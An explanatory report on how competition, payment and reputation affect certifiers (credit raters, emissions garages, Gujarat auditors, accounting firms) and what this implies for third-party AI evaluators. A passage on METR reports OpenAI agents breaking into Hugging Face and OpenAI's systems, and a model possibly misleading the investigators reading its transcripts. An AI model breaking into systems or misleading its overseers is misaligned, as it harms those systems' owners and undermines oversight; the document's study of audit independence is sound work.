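*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a ratings market in which an issuer sees each proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for it and publish it. Sophisticated investors realize that a missing rating was probably bad, while trusting investors take published ratings at face value and ignore the missing ones.

Suppose each agency independently identifies a bad investment correctly 80% of the time. If the issuer goes to one honest agency, the bad investment gets a good rating 20% of the time. If the issuer goes to two, it gets at least one good rating 36% of the time, and it can publish that rating and suppress a bad one. Investors who trust the published rating then buy too much. Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies serve the market worse than one, because the issuer hides the information the second agency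 could have added.

Competition can produce better results than monopoly if a single agency would inflate its ratings and two competing agencies would not. In the basic model, this happens only when few investors are trusting and a second rating adds little information. This advantage disappears in a two-period version, in which the damage to an agency's reputation depends on the profits it could have earned later. If all investors are sophisticated, that alone solves most of the problem, because the issuer has nobody to deceive.

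In the model, requiring the issuer to buy and publish ratings from both agencies is a better remedy than monopoly. Neither agency could then lose the fee by being strict, and investors would have all the available information. If agencies charged up front but publication stayed optional, they would have no reason to inflate ratings, but issuers could still hide bad ones. Up-front fees would also give agencies less reason to do careful work, so Bolton and colleagues want a regulator to oversee the agencies' methods.

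Shopping for ratings is more profitable when the asset is complex. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed this in 2009 with a model in which every agency reports its honest opinion. The agencies' opinions of a simple asset are nearly the same, so an issuer gains little by choosing among them. Their opinions of a complex asset differ more, so the most favorable one is further from the truth.

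A developer that publishes only its best score can make its product look much safer than it is, even if every certifier is honest. Suppose a product deserves a safety score of 50 out of 100, and five certifiers make normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five points. The highest of the five scores will average about 56. If the product is harder to judge and the standard deviation is 15 points, the highest score will average about 67.

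The result again depends on buyers not correcting for the selection. A buyer could subtract the expected exaggeration if they knew that the score was the best of five and how much the certifiers usually disagree.

### Fitch's growth in corporate ratings

The most cited field evidence concerns the growth of Fitch, the third-largest rating agency. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, the average rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport.

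Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used this difference to test what happened to the ratings of S&P and Moody's as Fitch gained ground. They covered 1995 to 2006 and adjusted for permanent differences between industries and for changes affecting all industries in the same year. Their main results were:

- Ratings rose. With an increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share (one standard deviation), about one firm in five was rated a notch higher. The estimate fell to one in nine after they compared each firm with itself over time and adjusted for its accounts, and it was then only weakly significant.
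- Individual bonds showed a smaller effect, about one bond in 17, in a sample of nearly 369,000 ratings.
- Ratings predicted defaults less well. Where Fitch's share was low, firms with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with investment-grade ratings. Where it was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.
- Ratings also explained less of the difference in interest rates between bonds.

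Shopping can't explain much of this, because S&P and Moody's rate essentially all public corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. A company that disliked its S&P rating could add one from Fitch but couldn't remove S&P's. Becker and Milbourn think competition instead reduced the future profits that rewarded careful work, much as in Strausz's model. Ratings also rose more for heavily indebted firms, which care most about their ratings, so pressure from clients probably played some part.

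The study's weakness is that Fitch chose where to grow, so Becker and Milbourn checked several alternative explanations. Fitch's share did not rise with an industry's profits or its demand for debt. Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, so Fitch had not simply entered industries that were harder to judge. Becker and Milbourn also reran the test using the growth predictable from Fitch's 1995 share.

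Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, reexamined the same market and disputed the causal reading. They found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobservable industry effects. For example, an industry might become safer in a way that its accounts don't show, which could both raise its ratings and lead Fitch to expand there. Adjusting for permanent differences between industries would not remove the effect of such a change.

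This seriously challenges the claim that competition inflated corporate ratings. But it is less obvious why ratings would also predict default poorly in an industry that had become safer, so that part of Becker and Milbourn's case is harder to dismiss. Even if their estimates are right, the average increase in ratings was small compared with what happened to mortgage securities.

Evidence from other countries tends to support Becker and Milbourn. S&P and Moody's hold more than 90% of the American market, which leaves little variation to study, so Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and colleagues looked at companies around the world. HKUST's *Market power and credit ratings globally and Japan* (2023) reports their finding that global agencies inflated ratings more after losing market power. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rating Agencies’ Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (2022), they explain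 that an agency suffers more for being too optimistic than for being too pessimistic. But this may also make a dominant agency too harsh, so stricter ratings aren't necessarily more accurate.

The effect of competition also seems to depend on who the competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after the smaller agency DBRS did, even though DBRS itself appeared fairly lenient. Pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

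### Catering to clients

A certifier can also relax its own standard to keep a client, which is called catering. Unlike shopping, catering may not require the client to approach another certifier or hide a failure.

In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of CDOs, John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang tried to distinguish shopping from catering. If issuers had mainly been shopping, AAA slices with only one rating should have performed worst, since a second agency would presumably have refused them an AAA. Instead, the slices with two ratings did worse, which points to catering. Investors had paid extra for securities with two ratings, apparently because they thought they were getting two independent opinions.

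Stopping shopping would therefore not have been enough. A rule that made issuers publish every rating would have revealed two AAAs and no failures.

### An entrant with stricter standards

S&P, by contrast, required a higher standard than A.M. Best for a comparable rating when it entered the market for rating insurance companies, where A.M. Best had held a monopoly. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2011), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, compared insurers that sought a second rating from S&P with others that had the same A.M. Best grade, and found that those that went to S&P were better than average for their grade.

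Doherty and colleagues explain this with a model close to Lizzeri's. In their model, a monopolist puts companies of differing quality into the same class and leaves part of the market unserved. The strongest companies in each class want to distinguish themselves from the weakest, so an entrant can attract them with a stricter scale.

S&P already had a reputation to back its stricter grade, and the insurers still had their ratings from A.M. Best. The study also looked at the arrival of a second agency, while Becker and Milbourn looked at the growth of a third. Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation works best with a modest amount of competition. A second certifier may help and further ones may do harm, but two markets aren't enough to establish that.

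### Emissions tests and an imaginary hip

Vehicle inspection better shows what happens when clients want only a pass. In New York State, car owners choose a private garage to test their vehicle's emissions, and state limits on fees leave little room to compete on price. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel (2013) analyzed about 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages.

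"Customer-Driven Misconduct" (Bennett et al., 2013), a study of vehicle emissions tests, found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. Those garages were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. New garages seemed to use leniency to attract business.

The sample is far larger than in any of the rating studies, and the garages all tested for the same thing. But the study compared places with different numbers of garages rather than adding competitors at random. Owners near many garages might have cleaner cars, although that alone wouldn't explain why customers were more likely to leave after a failure.

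Leniency was illegal and New York licensed the garages, but competition evidently still made them more lenient. This is a problem for Hadfield and Clark, who rely on the threat of losing a license to keep competing certifiers strict, though the state might have achieved more with frequent undercover tests. Most of the harm also fell on third parties, because a car's owner suffers only a tiny share of its pollution.

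In 2012, reporters for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as a manufacturer seeking approval from European certifiers for an artificial hip that didn't exist. Its design resembled a metal hip that its maker had recalled in 2010. A notified body in the Czech Republic was prepared to approve the fictitious hip.

One undercover operation can't show how common such leniency was, since the reporters were looking for weak certifiers. But a manufacturer with a bad product would look for them too, and would need to find only one, because a certificate from any notified body gives access to the whole EU market.

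The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation made it harder for manufacturers to shop for a lenient certifier. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must tell a new one about any earlier refusal or withdrawn application. The AI Act likewise requires an applicant to declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body. These rules target repeated attempts, so they do less to stop a manufacturer that already knows which body is the most lenient and applies there first.

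### When competition helps, and where AI stands

Competition seems to improve certification when clients want to stand out and the people who rely on the certificate compare certifiers. Strong insurers wanted a grade that weaker ones couldn't get. Some AI companies have the same incentive. A company that sells AI agents to banks might pay for a stricter certificate than its rival's if the banks knew the difference. Competing certifiers of security and reliability could therefore give those buyers better information than a monopoly would.

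On catastrophic risk, frontier developers are more like New York's car owners than like strong insurers. If the law requires a certificate, developers need a pass, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in the choice of certifier. A developer may want a strict certificate to reassure governments or its own staff, but it gains less from one than a strong insurer does from a better grade.

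The small number of AI developers makes the problem worse, because a certifier that fails one risks losing a much larger share of its business than a garage that fails a car. Bolton and colleagues find that credit raters are more likely to inflate ratings for clients who bring them more business, which is consistent with He and colleagues' evidence on large mortgage issuers.

AI also meets Skreta and Veldkamp's condition for profitable shopping among certifiers, because assessors have no settled way to measure the most serious risks and so may honestly disagree about them. Shared tests would reduce the disagreement, as they do for circuit breakers, but all the certifiers could then miss the same risks.

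The proposals differ most in whether they expose failed attempts. Under the FRONTIER Act, every report goes straight to the government, so a developer couldn't hide a bad one by changing certifiers, though it could still approach several certifiers before hiring one. The Joint Commitment has no comparable protection, so a company could talk to several auditors before December 31 and name only the one it hired.

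Lizzeri's result is a reason to specify in advance what a single body such as the proposed Standards Authority must publish. Its founders might prefer that it report only a pass, not detailed results that let customers compare their models, and it would have no competitor offering more detail.

ARI's plan assigns two examiners to each subject in its later phases, which comes closest to the compulsory second rating that Bolton and colleagues favor. The developer couldn't discard the stricter opinion. But the two examiners would have to reach their findings separately, or they might adjust their findings to each other's, as the rating agencies did with CDOs.

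## Does it matter who chooses and pays the certifier?

In the markets where competition seemed to make certifiers lenient, the client nearly always chose and paid the certifier, so comparing those markets can't show how much of the leniency came from the client's payment. The best available evidence on this question is an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that took both the choice and the payment away from the client.

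### How plants in Gujarat hired their auditors

Since 1996 Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied plants that hired a private firm to do the audit. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's regulator.

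The system already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, and they could lose it for filing inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but properly taking and analyzing the samples would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator expected this and gave the reports little more than a formal review.

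### The four changes

The researchers and the regulator took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put a random half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The new rules made four changes together:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Fixed pay from a common pool.** The auditor received 45,000 rupees whatever it reported. The money came from funds raised for the study.
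- **Re-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Rewards for accuracy.** In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the re-checks.

To score an auditor, the researchers subtracted each re-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the re-checks for that pollutant. They averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

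### Effects on reports and on pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the ordinary plants, which their auditors had not expected. The results for particles in boiler smoke show that auditors had been cheating by reporting plants over the legal limit as just below it. The auditors had placed 73% of ordinary plants in a narrow band just below the limit and only 7% above it, while the re-checks found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

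Across all pollutants, auditors at ordinary plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. So even if better auditors volunteered for the new system, that doesn't explain the result.

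Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of ordinary plants. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports, because it depends partly on a few very dirty ordinary plants. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

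The way the regulator enforced its limits probably explains this pattern. It seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for exceeding a limit slightly, but it did so in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit. Plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. An honest audit of an AI developer might likewise change little if nobody acts on the findings.

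### Why nobody knows which change did the work

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so each plant got all of them or none. The comparison shows the combined effect of the changes, but not how much random assignment, the common pool, the re-checks and the rewards each contributed.

Some clues come from outside the randomized comparison. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy rewards began, which suggests that the rewards helped. Late in the study, auditors who had recently been re-checked at an ordinary plant also became more accurate at ordinary plants.

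Higher pay alone probably had little effect. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor interested only in quick profit would have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings.

The researchers argue that the changes depended on one another. A plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen if nobody re-checked the readings. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract business even with re-checks. This argument is plausible, but it is not a finding of the experiment. The experiment would not directly support a scheme for AI that copied only the random assignment or the common pool.

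### When only the payer differs

Credit ratings provide a closer test of whether it matters who pays. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While investors paid S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where the temptation to please the issuer was greatest.

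Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a general change in the economy can't easily explain the result. Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, but we wouldn't expect an honest correction to favor the bonds that brought in the most money. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, found a similar pattern when they compared two later agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

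An agency paid by investors may also improve its rivals' ratings. In a 2014 study, Han Xia compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones, an agency then paid by investors, began covering them. S&P's ratings became more responsive to the companies' credit risk. Becker and Milbourn had found the opposite when Fitch, which is paid by issuers, gained market share. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so the improvement may have had other causes. But if Xia is right, one certifier that isn't paid by the companies it certifies can make the others more careful, because its ratings can expose flaws in theirs.

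In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer of its goods paid. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less training. Buyers did not choose at random which audits to pay for, and may have paid for those at factories they already distrusted.

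All three kinds of evidence suggest that being paid by the client makes certifiers somewhat more lenient, but none suggests that it always ruins certification. UL's record is a reason to doubt that it does.

### The Franken amendment

In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have taken the choice of rating agency away from issuers. A board under the SEC, made up mostly of investor representatives, would have assigned an agency to each new structured security. The board could have used a lottery, a rotation or the agencies' past accuracy, but could not have considered the issuer's preference. The issuer would still have paid the fee and could have bought further ratings from agencies it liked.

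The Dodd-Frank Act replaced the amendment with a study. It told the SEC to consider Franken's system and to adopt it, or a better alternative, if the SEC judged that a rule was in the public interest. This left the SEC free to adopt neither. Its staff reported in December 2012 and recommended only a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC tightened other rules on rating agencies in 2014 but never set up the board.

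Critics had raised several objections that the SEC would have had to answer. An agency sure of its share of assignments might have less reason to do good work. Investors might take a government-supervised assignment as an endorsement of the rating. Rewarding accuracy was also difficult, because it can take years, and often a recession, to show which agency rated well, whereas Gujarat's regulator could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again two weeks later.

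Another SEC remedy, already in force, required issuers to share their data with agencies they had not hired, so that those agencies could publish a second opinion. Hardly any agencies did, because nobody was paying them to.

### How AI evaluators are chosen and funded

The evaluator METR has already given up clients' fees and accepts no money from AI companies. Its income comes mainly from donations, including from foundations such as Pew and Packard, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, a stricter rule than it had before. When Barnes, METR's founder, explained its funding in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR was still open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they stayed below half of its income and did not come from senior decision-makers. Barnes said METR was "definitely not immune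 from conflicting incentives".

METR accepts free use of the companies' models. Its inquiry into the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, published as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. METR could not spend the credits on salaries, so they were a weaker inducement than a fee of the same size. But they left METR dependent on a model it was investigating. The agents had left more than a thousand very long transcripts, which the three investigators needed AI to read, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

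Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them, and that they noticed it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They also warned that relying on OpenAI's computing credits could weaken the inquiry. A foundation could have given METR $400,000 to buy the same computing, but that money could not have bought OpenAI's other help, which included raising METR's rate limit tenfold and removing safety filters that had blocked its work.

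OpenAI also controlled the terms. It set the dates the inquiry covered, and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was out of scope. It could remove any nonpublic information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It let METR quote 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had more than 100. METR also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

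In a footnote to the report, the investigators acknowledge that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. METR receives no fee, but this worry resembles a Gujarat auditor's worry about being hired again.

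OpenAI responded well to some of METR's complaints. The investigators had planned to spend two days on its premises but got six, and the number of transcripts they could read grew from about 285 to about 1,300 after they pointed out gaps. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the *Brief independent investigation* still criticized OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted evaluators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary.

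Anthropic went further in October 2026, giving six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it judges and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic itself chose METR and the two other evaluators it is working with, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has had a partnership with Anthropic since 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to other businesses.

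The first major report under this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers advance faster. That may well be true, but readers have to take METR's word for how well the evidence supports the conclusions.

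These terms are still much better than the earliest ones. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies. METR asked people not to describe that work as an audit.

Other evaluators charge for their work. Apollo Research generally asks the organizations that commission its evaluations for a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any payment that depends on the result, takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. No published study compares the findings of fee-charging and donor-funded evaluators on the same model.

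### Donors and friends

Donors may also prefer some findings over others. Many funders of AI safety work believe AI could cause a catastrophe, so an evaluator that keeps finding danger may raise money from them more easily. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics object to some evaluators' close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long treated AI as a leading risk.

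The same evaluators face the opposite complaint, that they are too close to the companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR. People in the field reply that the field has always been small, and that former employees of frontier developers are well qualified to judge the models.

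Some donors have financial ties as well. METR has received grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. A single large donor can also gain the kind of influence a large client has. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists in *Our funding* a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work. That is nearly twice the total of the donor's previous four grants, and Epoch AI would presumably find it hard to replace.

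There is no good evidence that donors have distorted an evaluator's findings. An evaluator that exaggerated risks might please some donors but lose invitations from developers, and these opposing pressures may not cancel out. Having a variety of donors would help, as would publishing enough of the evidence for people with other views to check it.

### Comparing the remedies

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh make the proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment. They want a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors, help finance them from industry fees and assign them to audits. They prefer overseeing private auditors to having an agency do all the work, because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced federal agencies' independence and expertise. But the clearinghouse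 would be federal too, so the White House might try to influence which auditor it assigned to each company.

The industry fees would be voluntary, which is a weakness if developers can also opt out of the audits. About 30% of the plants in Gujarat failed to submit a legally required report in a given year, and the researchers found signs that the dirtiest ordinary plants were among them. A developer with something to hide would have the same reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

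A compulsory levy would solve that problem and could replace the research funds that paid for Gujarat's pool. The levy need not be large. At 0.1% of revenue, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would pay $20 million a year, 50 times the value of the credits that METR used at OpenAI. However, a levy would not by itself change who chooses the certifier. In the second phase of ARI's plan, for example, developers would still choose their own, so lenient certifiers could attract more work.

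Like a buyer who pays for a factory audit, an insurer that pays for an AI audit would lose money if the auditor missed a problem. But the developer would still choose the insurer.

The easiest reform is to ban fees that depend on the result, as California's SB 813 already does for the verifiers it designates. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required payment up front. Such rules prevent a client from paying more for a good report, but a certifier that wants more work from the client still has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an evaluator charges a fixed $500,000 a year, and a harsh report lowers its chance of keeping the contract from 90% to 50%. The harsh report costs it $200,000 in expected income.

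| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Main remaining pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee, as at Apollo Research | The developer | The developer | Hope of being hired again |
| Donations, as at METR | The developer, by granting access | Donors | Need for access; donors' views |
| Levy alone | The developer | All developers, through a fund | Hope of being chosen again |
| Insurer payment | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer's wish to keep the developer as a client |
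| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Industry, through opt-in fees | Politics; developers that stay out |

AI proposals most readily copy the payment and assignment rules from the Gujarat package. They pay less attention to re-checks, which made it possible to reward accuracy in Gujarat. Re-checks would be harder for AI because two competent evaluators may disagree about what a test shows, but a second team could at least repeat the first team's work on a random sample of audits. ARI's paired examiners would come close to this.

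Donor-funded evaluators such as METR might be well suited to re-checking the work of evaluators that charge fees. They would not need to examine every model, and Xia's study suggests that even one rival that isn't paid by the companies it rates can make the others more careful. But they would need a legal right of access, because a developer that can refuse a re-check will probably refuse any it expects to fail.

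## Do reputation, liability and licensing punish a certifier for being wrong?

Re-checks make a certifier careful only if it loses something when they show it was wrong. It might lose future clients, a lawsuit or its license.

### The condition for honesty

Suppose a certifier has found a problem, and an honest report would drive the client away. Let *g* be the profit from keeping the client, *q* the chance that somebody later exposes the lenient verdict, and *V* everything the certifier would then lose, including future profit, fines and damages. Honesty pays better than leniency if

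*q* × *V* > *g*

If the client is worth $20 million and the chance of exposure is 10%, the certifier must have more than $200 million at stake, or more than $2 billion if the chance is 1%. Strausz's model is the special case in which buyers discover every false certificate.

If all clients are worth the same and would all leave after exposure, *V* is *g* times the number of clients, so the chance of exposure must be greater than one divided by the number of clients.

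| Chance of exposure | Stake needed to refuse a $20 million client | The same stake in equal clients |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100 million | 5 |
| 10% | $200 million | 10 |
| 1% | $2 billion | 100 |
| 0.1% | $20 billion | 1,000 |

A product laboratory with thousands of clients can therefore stay honest even if it seldom gets caught. A certifier of frontier models can't have nearly that many clients. A cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance. If a certifier had five of them as clients and no other business, it would need to expect to get caught more than 20% of the time to stay honest.

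Such a high chance of exposure is unlikely because disasters are rare. Suppose a lenient verdict on a model leads to a disaster 2% of the time, and investigators trace half of those disasters to something the certifier should have reported. The chance of exposure is then 1%. Delay weakens the threat further. If exposure comes ten years later and the certifier discounts future losses by 10% a year, the amount it must stand to lose to be deterred rises from $2 billion to about $5.2 billion.

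### When reputation is enough

In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) used a formal model to test rating agencies' long-standing argument that they would never risk their reputations for one client's fee. They found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates its ratings when its reputation is good enough, presumably because clients value a top grade most when it comes from a trusted agency.

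Income from other business also gives a certifier reason to be strict, because it could lose that income too. Suppose the certifier with five AI clients also had a business worth $300 million in future profit that would disappear if it were exposed. It would then have $400 million at stake, and a 5% chance of exposure would be enough to deter it. On this reasoning, a large accounting firm might have more reason than a specialist to be strict about AI, if a scandal over AI would hurt its accounting business.

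As evidence for the model, Mathis and colleagues show that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over eight years, other things being equal. However, the agencies' mistaken assumptions about house prices could also have raised that share.

The value of a reputation also changes with the economy. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, find that an agency is more likely to be inaccurate when fees are high, defaults are rare and other employers compete for its analysts. All three conditions held in the mortgage boom. AI evaluators now face the third, competition for staff, since AI developers can pay much more than they can.

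Cole and Cooley are more optimistic in *Rating Agencies*. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay, except for the distortion caused by issuers' ability to hide ratings they dislike. They see regulators' reliance on ratings as a cause of the problems with ratings. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy, quoted in Bradshaw's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2020), thinks companies would keep paying for ratings however poor they were, because legal rules effectively require them. If he is right, an exposed agency loses few clients, so *V* is small.

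The FRONTIER Act would create the same kind of legal demand by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO. A developer might well prefer an IVO that had proved too lenient, so the main threat to such an IVO would have to come from the government.

### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, seems to be the best example of a certifier that was punished for being wrong. It audited Enron, an energy company that hid debts in off-balance-sheet partnerships and went bankrupt in December 2001. Within a year Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

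By the condition above, Andersen should have been strict. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, about half for consulting and other services, while Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion. If profits were proportional to revenue, a 0.6% chance of exposure should have been enough to keep Andersen strict.

But the people who made the decisions had different stakes from the firm's. The partner who signs a report mostly stands to lose one client, even when the firm has billions at stake. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, worked on little else. In February 2001 a group of partners discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. One of Andersen's internal experts had objected to Enron's accounting, and in March, after Enron complained, Andersen took that expert off the account.

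It is also unclear how far Andersen's clients punished it for bad auditing. In June 2001 Andersen paid the SEC a $7 million fine over its audits of Waste Management, which had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion, and most clients stayed. Some large ones left in early 2002, after Andersen admitted that its staff had shredded Enron documents. Many more left after prosecutors charged the firm in March with obstructing justice. A jury convicted it in June, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after the firm had collapsed.

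Andersen's collapse left only four firms able to audit the largest companies, which made it harder to threaten to put any of them out of business. When KPMG admitted selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors settled for $456 million and an outside monitor instead of taking the firm to trial. The government could face the same problem with AI if only two or three IVOs had licenses.

### Did public inspection improve audits?

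Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board re-examines a selection of each audit firm's work and can fine or bar firms and individual auditors. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors can find a careless audit even if the client never goes bankrupt, so careless auditors are more likely to be caught.

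Most of the studies suggest that inspection helped:

- *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* used the fact that inspections began to affect different companies at different times. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after the new regime reached a company. Investors evidently trusted the figures more, though this doesn't prove that the figures were more accurate.
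- *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* comes closer to measuring accuracy. Auditors had been approving the internal controls of companies whose accounts later proved seriously wrong, so in 2010 the board told inspectors to concentrate on this. Where inspectors found more deficiencies, auditors went on to issue more adverse opinions, and they gave them to clients that deserved them. Audit fees also rose.
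- *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* compared small and midsize audit firms. Those that the board inspected every year did better audits, and charged more, than those it inspected every three years.

Researchers have to infer the quality of an audit from public data, and some of their measures are doubtful. Many studies treat a warning that a client may go out of business as a sign of a careful auditor. Aobdia used data on individual inspections in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* and found that audits with such warnings had more deficiencies. Some auditors may use the warning as a disclaimer instead of doing the work.

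Auditors also prepare for inspections they can predict. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* studied audit firms' checks on their own staff. Teams put extra work into the audits that were later selected for inspection. They returned to their previous level of effort after a good rating, but worked harder on that client's later audits after a bad one.

KPMG obtained confidential information about upcoming inspections from people at the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. Both organizations dismissed staff over the leak, according to Compliance Week's *All PCAOB articles*. The same page reports that regulators around the world found deficiencies in 42% of the audits they checked at the major accounting networks. The share among all audits is probably lower, because inspectors tend to choose risky ones. But the PCAOB's inspections director acknowledged in 2016 that recurring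 deficiencies would not "disappear overnight", according to the PCAOB's *Guided by a Mission*.

Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on financial auditing to argue for compulsory AI audits by professional auditors under government oversight. The studies support the oversight part of this proposal, particularly if inspectors come often and don't announce which audits they will check.

### What the rating agencies paid

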